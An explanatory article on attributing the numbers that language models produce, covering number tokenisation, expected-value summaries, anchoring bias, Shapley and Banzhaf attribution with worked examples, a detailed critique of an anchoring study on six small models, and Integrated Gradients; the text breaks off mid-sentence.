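# Explaining the numbers that large language models produce: feature attribution, anchoring and the limits of black-box access

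## How a language model produces a number, and what it means to attribute one

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next, selects one, appends it and repeats the process. People use these models to get numbers as well as prose, such as the chance that a borrower defaults, the salary a job candidate should request, the value of a house, a grade for an essay or the odds of an election result. The model returns a figure such as "45%", perhaps with a paragraph of reasons, but the figure does not show which parts of the prompt produced it.

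Researchers use several methods to explain a number that a language model produces. They delete or alter parts of the prompt and measure how the answer changes, trace the computation inside the network, compare the model's stated reasons with its behaviour, and build forecasting systems that show the weight of each input. All of these methods depend on what kind of object the model's number is and what it means to attribute part of it to part of the prompt.

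### Numbers as strings of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text ranging from a single character to a whole word. It has no separate channel for quantities. To answer "45%", a model that handles digits singly writes three tokens, and the probability of the answer is a product of three conditional probabilities, each of which also depends on the prompt:

P("45%") = P("4") × P("5" given "4") × P("%" given "45")

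With invented values of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, the product is 0.135. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum: −1.20 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −2.00, in units called nats. The last factor matters because, until the model writes the percent sign, a "4" could still become 4%, 45% or 400. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, use the same product to define a probability for every number that a model can write. For numbers between 0 and 1, they describe it as a tree in which the first digit picks a wide interval and each later digit subdivides it.

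Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *Benford's Curse* (2025) lists Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 among the models that use one token per digit, and Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 among those that group digits. Newer Llama versions and the latest open GPT models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). With a commercial model, outsiders have to infer the split. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports how many tokens two of Anthropic's Claude models use for progressively longer runs of digits. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digit and so on, which fits groups of three, but the tool returns only totals, so it cannot prove where the boundaries lie.

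In a model of that kind, "45" would be one token, and the product above would have two factors. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the number 100 takes one token in Llama 3, three in Gemma and Qwen, and four in Mistral and Phi, where a leading space adds one. P("45%") means the same thing in every case, since the product always runs over the whole string. But someone who inspects only the first token sees the whole number with a grouped tokenizer and only the leading digit with a single-digit one.

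Training penalises a language model for wrong tokens, and the penalty ignores numerical distance. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) points out that if the right answer is 1.0, a regression method penalises 0.9 less than 0.1, whereas the token-level penalty treats both as simply wrong. A model can still learn from its data that nearby numbers are alternatives to each other, but the objective doesn't force it to, so 44% and 46% won't necessarily get probabilities close to that of 45%.

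### The printed, the most probable and the expected number

The number a language model outputs is one sample from a probability distribution over strings. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "20%", 0.25 each to "25%" and "30%", and 0.20 to "60%". The most probable answer is 20% and the median is 25%. The probability-weighted mean, or expected value, is 31.75%, which is not one of the four possible answers. A user who asks once has a one-in-five chance of getting 60%.

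Setting the model to take the most likely token at every step removes the randomness, but it doesn't always produce the most likely number. Suppose "4" is the most likely first digit, with probability 0.40, but the second digit varies so much that no number in the forties has a probability above 0.12. Suppose also that "3" has probability 0.35 and is followed by "5" four times in five. The model will output a number in the forties, even though the most likely number is 35, with probability 0.28.

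The best summary of the distribution depends on how errors are penalised. As Song and Bahri note, the mean minimises expected squared error, the median minimises expected absolute error, and the mode (the most probable value) maximises the chance of being exactly right. The mean is also useful for explanation because it can change even when a shift in the distribution is too small to alter the printed figure.

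Computing it takes a list of candidates. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, scores all 101 strings from "0%" to "100%" by summing the log-probabilities of their tokens, turns the scores back into probabilities and divides each by their total, so that they add up to one. In symbols, with P(i) for the model's probability of the string "i%":

p(i) = P(i) / [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(100)]

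Expected value of the answer = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 100 × p(100)

Normalising hides how much of the model's total probability the 101 candidates hold. If the model is more likely to begin with "I would guess" or write "forty-five percent", they may hold very little, but the normalised figures will look just as orderly as if they held nearly all of it. Valencia-Clavijo also lists the fixed set of strings as a limitation, because it may not represent what the model would write freely. A closed list does protect against outliers, which are a real problem for prices but a minor one for percentages. Song and Bahri observe that a model can have a tiny chance of writing an enormous number, and a single such sample can badly distort the average.

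Most of the evidence that the choice of summary matters in practice comes from models that grade other models' output. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean of the grader's score distribution consistently did better than the mode, whether the model rated answers singly, in pairs or in lists. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the mean "usually" does better, and that the best range of scores varies by grader and dataset. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains that the mode reduces quite different distributions to the same number. For example, a grader that puts a probability of 0.9 on a score of 4 and 0.1 on 5 has a mean of 4.1, and one that puts 0.6 on 4 and 0.4 on 2 has a mean of 3.2, but the mode is 4 in both cases. These studies use short grading scales, so their results may not carry over to salaries or forecasts.

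Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, so the probabilities they assign to possible answers depend on that reasoning as well as the prompt. The same study of judgment distributions found that the distribution often becomes sharper after written reasoning, with the mean close to the mode. But given the same prompt, a model may assign a probability of 0.97 to "45%" after one chain of reasoning and 0.97 to "30%" after another. Estimating the distribution for the prompt alone therefore requires averaging over many complete runs.

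### Anchoring

Anchoring, a well-studied influence on numerical estimates, can be used to test explanations of those estimates. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the true value was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. For the question about African countries, the median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

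The number on the wheel is an anchor, and the shift toward it is anchoring. The anchors were 55 points apart and the median estimates were 20 points apart, so the estimates moved by a little over a third of the distance between the anchors. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from an initial value and stop adjusting too soon. They found it even when nobody supplied the starting point. High-school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320, gave a median of 2,250, while students who saw the same product in ascending order gave a median of 512.

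The wheel is useful for judging explanations because the experimenter knows in advance how much weight its number should get. A random spin carries no information about the United Nations, so any effect it has on the answers is a bias, and comparing the two groups measures that effect without relying on introspection. The same test works on a model. If swapping the wheel's number moves the model's answer by ten points, an explanation that cites only the question and the background facts leaves out something that affected the answer. Bias is harder to isolate in ordinary prompts. A seller's asking price may anchor a valuation, but it is also evidence about the house, so some movement toward it is reasonable.

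### Features, payoffs and removal

Attribution assigns each part of the input a score for its contribution to some quantity of the output. In the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from explanation in general, which also includes examples, rules and counterfactual cases. The parts of the input are called features. In a prompt, a feature can be a token, a sentence or a labelled field, and the analyst chooses how to divide the prompt. The quantity that the scores divide up is called the payoff, and v(S) is the payoff when the prompt contains only the features in the set S.

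*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods differ in only three ways: how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they combine the measurements into a result for each feature.

Removing a feature is difficult because something has to replace it. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish three replacements: a fixed substitute, an average over values drawn from the whole dataset, and an average over values that fit the remaining features. For a loan application that states an occupation and an income, these options would mean blanking out the income, substituting incomes from the whole population, or substituting incomes that people in that occupation earn. Blanking is easiest, and Valencia-Clavijo does it by replacing the field with an empty string. But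 it can leave broken text unlike the model's usual input, so part of the measured change may be a reaction to the damage. Averaging over values that fit the remaining features avoids this problem but requires estimating which values fit.

Changing the reference point can change an attribution even when the model and its prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so that its output is 1. With a reference of (0, 0), each input is credited with half the output, because raising either one alone leaves the product at 0, but with a reference of (1, 0), the second input gets all the credit. Anchoring experiments also depend on a reference point. The two groups in the 1974 experiment show the effect of 65 relative to 10, but not the effect of either number relative to no wheel, and both numbers could in principle push estimates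 up.

An attribution also depends on the choice of payoff. Suppose a field doubles the model's probability for each candidate answer, "0%" through "100%", perhaps by making it clear that the answer should be a percentage. Each log-probability rises by 0.69 nats, so an attribution that uses log-probability as the payoff gives the field a positive score. But the expected value of the answer stays the same, because the doubling cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Explaining why an estimate is high requires a payoff that rises with the estimate.

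### Three fields, three answers

The remaining step is to turn many payoffs into one score per feature. In an invented example, a prompt has an anchor field A ("The wheel landed on 65"), a question field Q (the percentage of African countries in the United Nations) and a context field C (some background on the organisation). The payoff is the expected value of the answer. With three fields there are eight possible prompts, and the table pairs them to show what A adds to each combination of the other fields.

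| Fields already present | Answer without A | Answer with A | Difference | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 60 | +10 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Q | 30 | 42 | +12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| C | 50 | 62 | +12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Q and C | 28 | 36 | +8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The simplest score compares the full prompt with the same prompt minus the anchor: 36 − 28 = 8. That uses only the bottom row. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the joint winnings of a group of players, uses all four. For n features it is

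Shapley value of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials have a plain reading. Add the fields one at a time in random order, and record how much the answer moves when A arrives. Of the six possible orders, A comes first in two (+10 each), second in two (+12 each, once after Q and once after C) and last in two (+8 each). The average is 60/6 = 10.

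The Banzhaf value drops the orders and gives every set the same weight:

Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

For A this is (10 + 12 + 12 + 8)/4 = 10.5. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described his value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". That description also fits the Banzhaf value, but the two values define "at random" differently. Shapley's weights make every coalition size equally likely, whereas Banzhaf's make every individual coalition equally likely, so middle sizes are more likely because more coalitions have those sizes.

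| Field | Shapley | Banzhaf | Removal from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10.5 | 8 |
| Q | −22 | −21.5 | −26 |
| C | −2 | −1.5 | −6 |
| Sum | −14 | −12.5 | −24 |

Adding all three fields changes the answer from 50 to 36, and only the Shapley column sums to that change of −14. This property, called efficiency, is one of four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The other three are that interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the payoff gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two payoffs are the sums of their scores. Efficiency is much of the appeal of SHAP, a family of methods and a software library that estimate Shapley values for model predictions. Banzhaf values are also the only ones that satisfy a certain set of conditions, which *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) describes as slightly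 different from the set for Shapley values.

All three scores for A are valid because, as Lin and colleagues show, they are different weightings of the same set of predictions. The 8 is how far the estimate will fall if the anchor is deleted from this prompt. The 10 is the anchor's share when the whole difference between the estimates for the empty and full prompts is divided among the fields, with nothing left over. The 10.5 is the anchor's average effect if each of the other fields is as likely to be present as absent, which suits a question about its influence across many possible prompts. Reporting any of these figures without saying which it is would be an error. The Banzhaf scores sum to −12.5, but that sum isn't a total to be divided among the fields, so dividing A's 10.5 by it to get a "share" of the answer would be meaningless.

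The top row of the example is questionable because it measures the wheel's effect on the answer when there is no question. Half of A's weight, under both Shapley and Banzhaf, falls on prompts without a question. The starting value of 50 is the average over the candidate percentages when the model has no text to go on. One remedy is to keep Q in every prompt and treat only A and C as features. The starting value then becomes 30, the total change becomes +6, and the Shapley values are 10 for A and −4 for C. A's value happens to stay the same, but C's doubles, and the prompt now appears to raise the estimate instead of lowering it. For most purposes this version is easier to defend, because there is no need to explain the model's answer to an empty prompt.

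### What different levels of access allow

How much of this an investigator can do depends on their access to the model. One who sees only its text output can send each version of the prompt many times and average the numbers, but the averages will be noisy. If single answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean of 100 runs has a standard error of 1.5. Plain removal subtracts one such mean from another, so its standard error is about 2.1. In the three-field example, the standard error is about 1.1 for A's Shapley value and slightly less for its Banzhaf value. These are lower because both values use eight prompts instead of two, which takes four times as many model calls. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which values training examples rather than prompt fields, proves the general result behind the small difference between them, that among averages whose weights depend only on the size of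 the set, equal weights are the most robust to noise in the payoff. Averaging does not correct a badly chosen payoff or a nonsensical prompt.

When an interface returns token probabilities along with the text, most of the sampling is unnecessary. If the model answers without first writing out its reasoning, one pass over each candidate string gives its exact log-probability, and the expected value can be calculated from these. Some interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each step, which is often enough to recover the main candidates but not to score all 101. Valencia-Clavijo, who ran the method on six models with public weights, notes that its dependence on log-probabilities limits where it can be used.

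With full access to the weights, an investigator can use methods that querying cannot reproduce exactly. One is to compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes as the input representation changes. Integrated Gradients sums these along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Investigators can also read the network's intermediate states and overwrite them during computation to test whether a particular component carries the anchor's influence to the answer. Attribution by removal can show that deleting the wheel moves the estimate by eight points, but it would give the same score to any two networks that respond alike to every prompt, however differently they work inside.

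## Attributing an anchored percentage to the parts of the prompt

Valencia-Clavijo put the 1974 wheel question and variants of it to six small language models. The study measures how far the anchor moves each model's estimate, then calculates how much of the output to attribute to the anchor. The first version, from November 2025, used Shapley values, and a later revision uses Banzhaf values. *CBEval* (2024) had already calculated Shapley scores to check whether a model's bias came from an "anchor token". Valencia-Clavijo can calculate the values exactly because the study scores four whole prompt fields instead of many tokens.

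### Four fields and sixteen prompts

The prompt template has four fields. The scene introduces the number ("The roulette wheel landed on"), and the anchor is the number itself, either 10 or 65 in the original version of the question. The comparative field is a question about whether the true percentage is larger or smaller than the anchor, and the absolute field is a request for a best guess. The anchor appears twice in the prompt, after the scene and at the end of the comparative question.

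For each prompt, the program calculates the log-probabilities of the 101 candidates from "0%" to "100%". The calculation involves no randomness, so a second run gives the same figures. The behavioural result is the expected value of the answer with the high anchor minus the expected value with the low one.

For the attribution, the payoff is the log-probability of a single candidate, such as "45%". When the program empties a field, the template's punctuation stays in place. Four fields have 16 subsets, and the program runs all of them. The anchor's Banzhaf value gives equal weight to the eight subsets of the other three fields. These are the eight prompts that contain the anchor, with some wording cut:

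| Other fields present | Prompt with the anchor at 65 | Banzhaf weight | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65. 65? | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| scene | The roulette wheel landed on 65. 65? | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| comparative | 65. Is the percentage … smaller than 65? | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| absolute | 65. 65? What is your best guess …? | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| scene, comparative | The roulette wheel landed on 65. Is the percentage … smaller than 65? | 1/8 | 1/12 |
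| scene, absolute | The roulette wheel landed on 65. 65? What is your best guess …? | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| comparative, absolute | 65. Is the percentage … smaller than 65? What is your best guess …? | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| all three | The complete prompt | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The study averages these values over the 101 candidates and compares the averages for the two anchors. It reads a positive difference as a larger contribution from the high anchor. Write ℓᵢ(S, a) for the log-probability of candidate i when the prompt contains the fields in S and the anchor a, and ℓᵢ(S) for the same quantity without an anchor. The Banzhaf value and the difference between its two versions are then

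βᵢ(a) = (1/8) Σ [ℓᵢ(S, a) − ℓᵢ(S)]

βᵢ(65) − βᵢ(10) = (1/8) Σ [ℓᵢ(S, 65) − ℓᵢ(S, 10)]

The prompts without an anchor cancel because they are identical whether the missing number was 10 or 65. This leaves the effect of replacing 10 with 65, averaged over the eight prompts in the table. The behavioural result already measures that effect in the complete prompt, so the attribution is not independent evidence of anchoring. It gives the same effect in different units, averaged with the effects in seven incomplete prompts that no one would send.

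### How far the estimates moved

Valencia-Clavijo treats the African question as a control and leaves it out of the overall results, since the models may have seen the famous experiment in training. The main analysis uses questions about five other groups of UN members: Asian, South American, English-speaking, EU and French-speaking countries. Each model gets every question with two pairs of anchors. The first pair is always 10 and 65, and the second, also 55 points apart, ranges from 15 and 70 to 35 and 90. That makes ten comparisons per model and 60 in total. The higher anchor produced the higher estimate in 58 of them, and both exceptions came from Llama-2-7B.

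The size of the effect is harder to summarise because it varied widely between models. The study's headline figure is a median shift of 7.17 points, compared with 20 in the human experiment. This figure can be reproduced from the published results by subtracting each model's median estimate under the 10 anchor from its median estimate under the 65 anchor, then taking the median of the six differences. The shift was larger than the human one in Falcon-RW-1B (28.2 points) and Gemma-2B (28.7), and much smaller in the other four models: Llama-2-7B (5.4), Phi-2 (5.6), GPT-Neo-125M (6.0) and GPT-2 (8.3).

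Subtracting medians in this way can also hide large shifts, because the median estimate may come from a different question under each anchor. Llama's estimates on the five questions shifted by 25.2, 4.5, −5.9, 46.2 and 5.4 points, but subtracting the medians gives a shift of only 5.4. The median of all 30 individual shifts is 12.3 points, much closer to the human result. That comparison is still loose, because the human medians summarise many people's answers to one question, while the models' medians summarise answers to several questions.

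Averages over all ten comparisons show how differently the models behave. The attribution column uses the Shapley values from the first version.

| Model | Average shift in the estimate (points) | Average change in the anchor's attribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | +1.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | +0.34 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | +0.02 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | +0.13 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 | −0.22 |
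| Phi-2 | 5.6 | +0.56 |

Some of these shifts look more like copying than like an estimate pulled toward an anchor. With 65 in the prompt, Llama's expected values on the five questions were 64.9, 65.8, 61.5, 64.3 and 64.7, even though the questions have very different answers. On the EU question, its estimate rose from 30.9 with an anchor of 30 to 84.2 with an anchor of 85, a shift of 97% of the distance between the anchors. The people in the 1974 experiment shifted by a little over a third of the distance between theirs. Llama generates text by continuing the prompt, so it may repeat a number that has just appeared there twice.

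Copying may also explain part of the strangest result in the study. On the African question, Llama's expected value was 0.11 with the low anchor and 62.95 with the high one. Valencia-Clavijo thinks it very likely that the model had seen the experiment in training. But the published human medians were 25 and 45, so memorising them would not obviously lead to these numbers. Copying would account for the 62.95 but not the 0.11. Distinguishing copying from a biased estimate requires evidence from inside the network, or at least the whole distribution of answers.

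The expected value can also look like an estimate when the model barely has one. GPT-Neo's figure for South American countries was 48.2 with the low anchor and 52.9 with the high one, although these countries are only about 6% of UN members. For the low anchor, the study's range for the average of 100 draws is almost 15 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 38 points for a single draw. If all 101 candidates were equally likely, the standard deviation would be 29. GPT-Neo must therefore put much of its probability near both ends of the scale, and the 48.2 is an average of very low and very high answers. The shift of 4.6 points reflects a change in the balance between them, which is a weaker kind of anchoring than a person moving a considered guess.

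### A score that mostly follows the attribution

The study's Anchoring Bias Sensitivity Score combines the shift in expected value, the change in the anchor's attribution, the results of significance and robustness tests, and whether the shift and the attribution change are in the same direction. Gemma-2B has the highest score, 9.83, followed by Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, and GPT-Neo-125M has the lowest, −1.95.

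Phi-2 ranks high even though its estimates moved less on average than those of any other model. Falcon's estimates moved almost four times as far, yet it ranks in the bottom half. The scaling of the score explains this, because a shift of 20 points adds at most 0.2 to the score, while a rise of one nat in the attribution can add 0.76. Ranking the models by average attribution change alone gives the same top three and the same last place.

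The score is therefore a poor guide to which model's answers an irrelevant number will distort most. GPT-Neo's estimates rose with the anchor in all ten comparisons, while its attribution fell in eight of them, so its negative score doesn't show that it resisted the anchor or moved away from it. The shift in a model's estimates divided by the distance between the anchors is more useful for deciding whether to trust its percentages, and it can be calculated without attribution.

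### Why the attribution can fall while the estimate rises

The mismatch in GPT-Neo comes from comparing two quantities that need not move together. The estimate depends on how the candidates share out their total probability, whereas the attribution averages their log-probabilities before normalisation. Suppose that replacing 10 with 65 adds the same constant c to the log-probability of every candidate, in every one of the eight prompts. Then

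Change in attribution = (1/101) Σ [(ℓᵢ + c) − ℓᵢ] = c

New p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ + c) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ + c) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ) = old p(i)

If a field doubles every candidate's probability, c = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Whenever c is positive, the study records a larger contribution from the high anchor even though the estimate has not moved. The same argument applies to Shapley values because their weights also add up to one.

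A small invented example with three candidates produces GPT-Neo's pattern:

| Candidate | Probability with anchor 10 | Probability with anchor 65 | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.020 | 0.005 | −1.39 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.010 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |

The expected value rises from 34% to 46%, because the low candidates lose more than the high one. But no candidate gains, so the average log-probability falls by 0.69 nats. The higher anchor makes the model less likely to write a percentage at all, and raises the percentages it does write. That could easily happen in a model like GPT-Neo, which might follow a question with another question or a line of prose.

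The average log-probability also depends on how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidates. For a fixed total, it is highest when all the candidates are equally likely and falls as the model concentrates on a few of them. So an anchor strong enough to move most of the probability to "65%" can lower the attribution by doing so. Neither the total nor the evenness indicates whether the estimate is high or low. Reversing the order of the candidates, so that 0% swaps with 100% and 1% with 99%, would leave the average unchanged but turn an estimate of 30% into 70%.

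For small changes, the link between log-probabilities and the estimate is

Change in expected value ≈ Σ p(i) × (i − expected value) × (change in ℓᵢ)

A candidate has more weight in this sum if the model gives it a high probability and if it is far from the current estimate. Candidates above the estimate and those below it contribute with opposite signs. The study's average weights all 101 candidates equally, including those that the model would almost never write.

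Using the expected value as the payoff would solve the problem with the units. The difference between the anchor's two Banzhaf values would then be how many points higher the estimate is with an anchor of 65 than with 10, averaged over the eight combinations of the other fields. In the complete prompt, the difference between the two estimates is the behavioural shift. The average could have the opposite sign from the shift only if the anchor had a different effect in the incomplete prompts. With log-probabilities as the payoff, an opposite sign could also come from a change in the total or the evenness, and the published figures for GPT-Neo aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

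After a prompt such as "65. 65?", the model may assign almost no probability to the 101 candidates. Normalising their probabilities would hide this, but reporting their total before normalisation alongside the expected value would reveal it.

### Broken sentences

Changing the payoff does not fix the prompts themselves. Prompts with at least one field missing receive seven eighths of the weight under the Banzhaf value and three quarters under the Shapley value. Two of the eight prompts contain no question, and they receive a quarter and a third of the weight, respectively. Removing the comparative field causes a further problem in the English-speaking, EU and French-speaking questions, because that field names the group of countries. Without it, the prompt does not specify whose percentage to estimate, though the last sentence of the first two questions still refers to "their" percentage.

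*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines this problem in text classifiers. Hase and colleagues object that a model never learned how to treat inputs with parts removed, so its response depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. Earlier critics had objected that when a removal changes the output, no one can tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input is responsible. Hase and colleagues consider that argument too weak, because in either case the change is a fact about the given trained model.

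Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. Every explanation of this classifier compares its prediction for the real word with its prediction for a mask symbol, an input that never occurred in training. The anchoring study has a similar difficulty. Two copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starts might agree on the complete wheel question but disagree on "65. 65?". The anchor would then get different scores in the two models, even though they behave alike in use.

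Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on inputs with most of their tokens removed, so that incomplete text resembles its training data. This made their models much more robust to token removal and reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. The method is less useful for investigating an existing language model, because the retrained model is no longer the one whose answers need explaining.

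Another option is to keep a token's place in the sentence and treat its identity as unknown. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by comparing the probability of the response with and without knowledge of that token:

Score = log [ P(response given the prompt) / P(response given the prompt with the token unknown) ]

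The denominator is a weighted average of the response's probability with each token t in the vocabulary placed in the gap. The weight is the probability of t given the text on both sides. A language model predicts only from left to right, so the method uses Bayes' rule to calculate this weight from the probability of t after the earlier text and the probability of the later text once t is in place. After "The roulette wheel landed on", most of the weight would go to plausible wheel numbers, which would keep the sentence intact.

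The anchor appears twice in the prompt, so both copies have to vary together. If the method hides only the 65 after the scene, the copy in the comparative question makes 65 by far the most likely substitute, and the score for the hidden copy will be close to zero. The payoff is still the log-probability of one response, so the score measures support for that particular answer and doesn't show whether the estimate went up or down.

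A wheel of fortune allows a simpler fix, since its distribution is known. An investigator can put each number from 0 to 100 into both places, which keeps every prompt in complete English, then record the model's expected estimate for each number and average the results. The difference between the estimate for 65 and that average is the effect of landing on 65 compared with an ordinary spin. The 101 estimates would also show whether the model's answer moves in proportion to the anchor, copies it, or ignores it beyond some distance, which can't be determined from two anchors.

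Because the prompt prints the anchor twice, attribution to a single anchor field also can't separate the effect of the wheel from that of the comparative question. A wheel result is plainly random, but asking whether a share is above or below 65% may imply that 65% is a sensible threshold. Two of the variants also make the randomness less clear by introducing the anchor as "the number you received" or by asking the model to imagine having just seen it. Splitting the anchor into two fields would separate the two influences and only raise the number of subsets from 16 to 32.

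### One comparison and 101 strings

Valencia-Clavijo tests for statistical significance with a paired t-test that compares the log-probability of each of the 101 candidates under the two anchors. All 101 differences come from the same two prompts, so they amount to a single comparison. They also depend on each other. For example, in a model that writes one digit at a time, every candidate from "40%" to "49%" shares the probability of its first "4". Valencia-Clavijo also runs a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and a permutation test, but both use the same 101 differences.

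The t-test also measures the wrong quantity. It tests whether the average log-probability changed, but the plus or minus sign beside the result comes from the expected value. A lot of probability can move from the answer 30% to the answer 85% without changing the average log-probability, and a slight but uniform change in all the candidates can produce a tiny p-value. Llama's shift of 53.3 points on the EU question, the largest outside the control, is not significant by this test, while Phi-2's shift of 1.5 points on the South American question is marked at the highest significance level, p < 0.01.

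The direction of the behavioural effect doesn't depend on these tests. Five models moved toward the higher anchor in all ten comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, all ten would go the same way about 1 time in 500. But the comparisons aren't fully independent, because they use five topics twice and all concern UN membership. They therefore support a claim about this kind of question more than one about numerical estimates in general.

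The revision concedes the main statistical point by describing the p-values as "conditional diagnostics" because the candidates are not independent observations. Its other conclusions are also more careful. The first version presents attribution as evidence "confirming that the anchor field influences these shifts", and suggests that the three lowest-scoring models, which are also the smallest, may resist anchoring better. The shifts don't support that suggestion, since Falcon moved by 21 points on average and the larger Phi-2 by less than 6. The revision says instead that behavioural anchoring "does not necessarily imply stronger anchor-field contributions", and notes that some models with low scores shifted substantially. Both versions rank the same three models highest.

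The study's stated limits include the fixed list of answers, the need for log-probabilities and the lack of any claim about mechanisms inside the models. Valencia-Clavijo also warns against treating the models as straightforward substitutes for human participants, and calls for tests on models trained to follow instructions. Such tests matter because all six models date from 2019 to early 2024 and do little more than continue text. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, studied newer Llama and Qwen models and found that anchoring weakens as a model's confidence rises.

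## Gradient attribution of digits and forecast series

The wheel prompt has only four fields, so Valencia-Clavijo could run all 16 subsets. A prompt that lists 100 past values of a series and asks for the next one has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of those values, far too many to run. Gradient methods avoid this by calculating the output's sensitivity to all tokens at once, but they need access to the model's weights.

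A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. A token such as "65" can't change slightly, but its embedding can, and a gradient measures how fast the payoff changes in response. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library that takes gradients at the embeddings and combines them into one score per token. The default payoff is the log-probability of the output string, but users can substitute their own.

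### Integrated Gradients

The gradient at an input can be zero for a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. Moving from a baseline of x = 0 to the actual input of x = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the curve is flat there.

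Their method, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way. With F for the payoff and α for the fraction of the path covered, the score for dimension i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. A token's score is the sum of the scores for each dimension of its embedding.

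The scores always add up to the difference between the payoffs at the two ends of the path, provided that F has no jumps:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness, and it corresponds to the efficiency of Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it especially desirable when people use a network's score as a number, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can still divide the same total differently. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1 because it is the smaller one along the entire path from the baseline. Shapley values split the credit equally because raising either input alone leaves the minimum at 0.

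A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, and they advise adding points if the error is larger. For text, they recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero, although no real text has such embeddings.

An anchoring study could use a more natural baseline, the same prompt with 10 in place of 65. Every other token has the same embedding at both ends of the path, so its score is zero. If the output being attributed is the expected value of the answer, the scores of the anchor tokens add up to the whole anchoring shift. Each copy of the number would get its own score, which would separate the effect of the wheel result from that of the comparative question. The path would still pass through embeddings between those of 10 and 65 that don't correspond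 to any number. Researchers also apply the same integration to connections inside a network to find which ones carry an anchor's influence.

### A digit is both an output and an input

When a model writes "45%" one digit at a time, the "4" is an output at the first step and part of the input at the second. An attribution for the "5" can therefore give credit to the "4" as well as to the prompt. In this invented example, the scores are contributions in nats to the log-probability of each digit:

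| Digit explained | Anchor | Question | Earlier digit "4" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.9 | 0.6 | – | 1.5 |
| "5" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The anchor supplied 60% of the support for the "4", which in turn supplied two thirds of the support for the "5". The row for "5" shows only the quarter that the anchor supplied directly, so reading that row alone understates the anchor's influence.

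Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass this credit back to the prompt. Their method, CAGE, sets negative scores to zero, rescales each row so that it adds up to one, and then redistributes the share of each generated token according to that token's own row. In the example, the anchor's share of the "5" becomes

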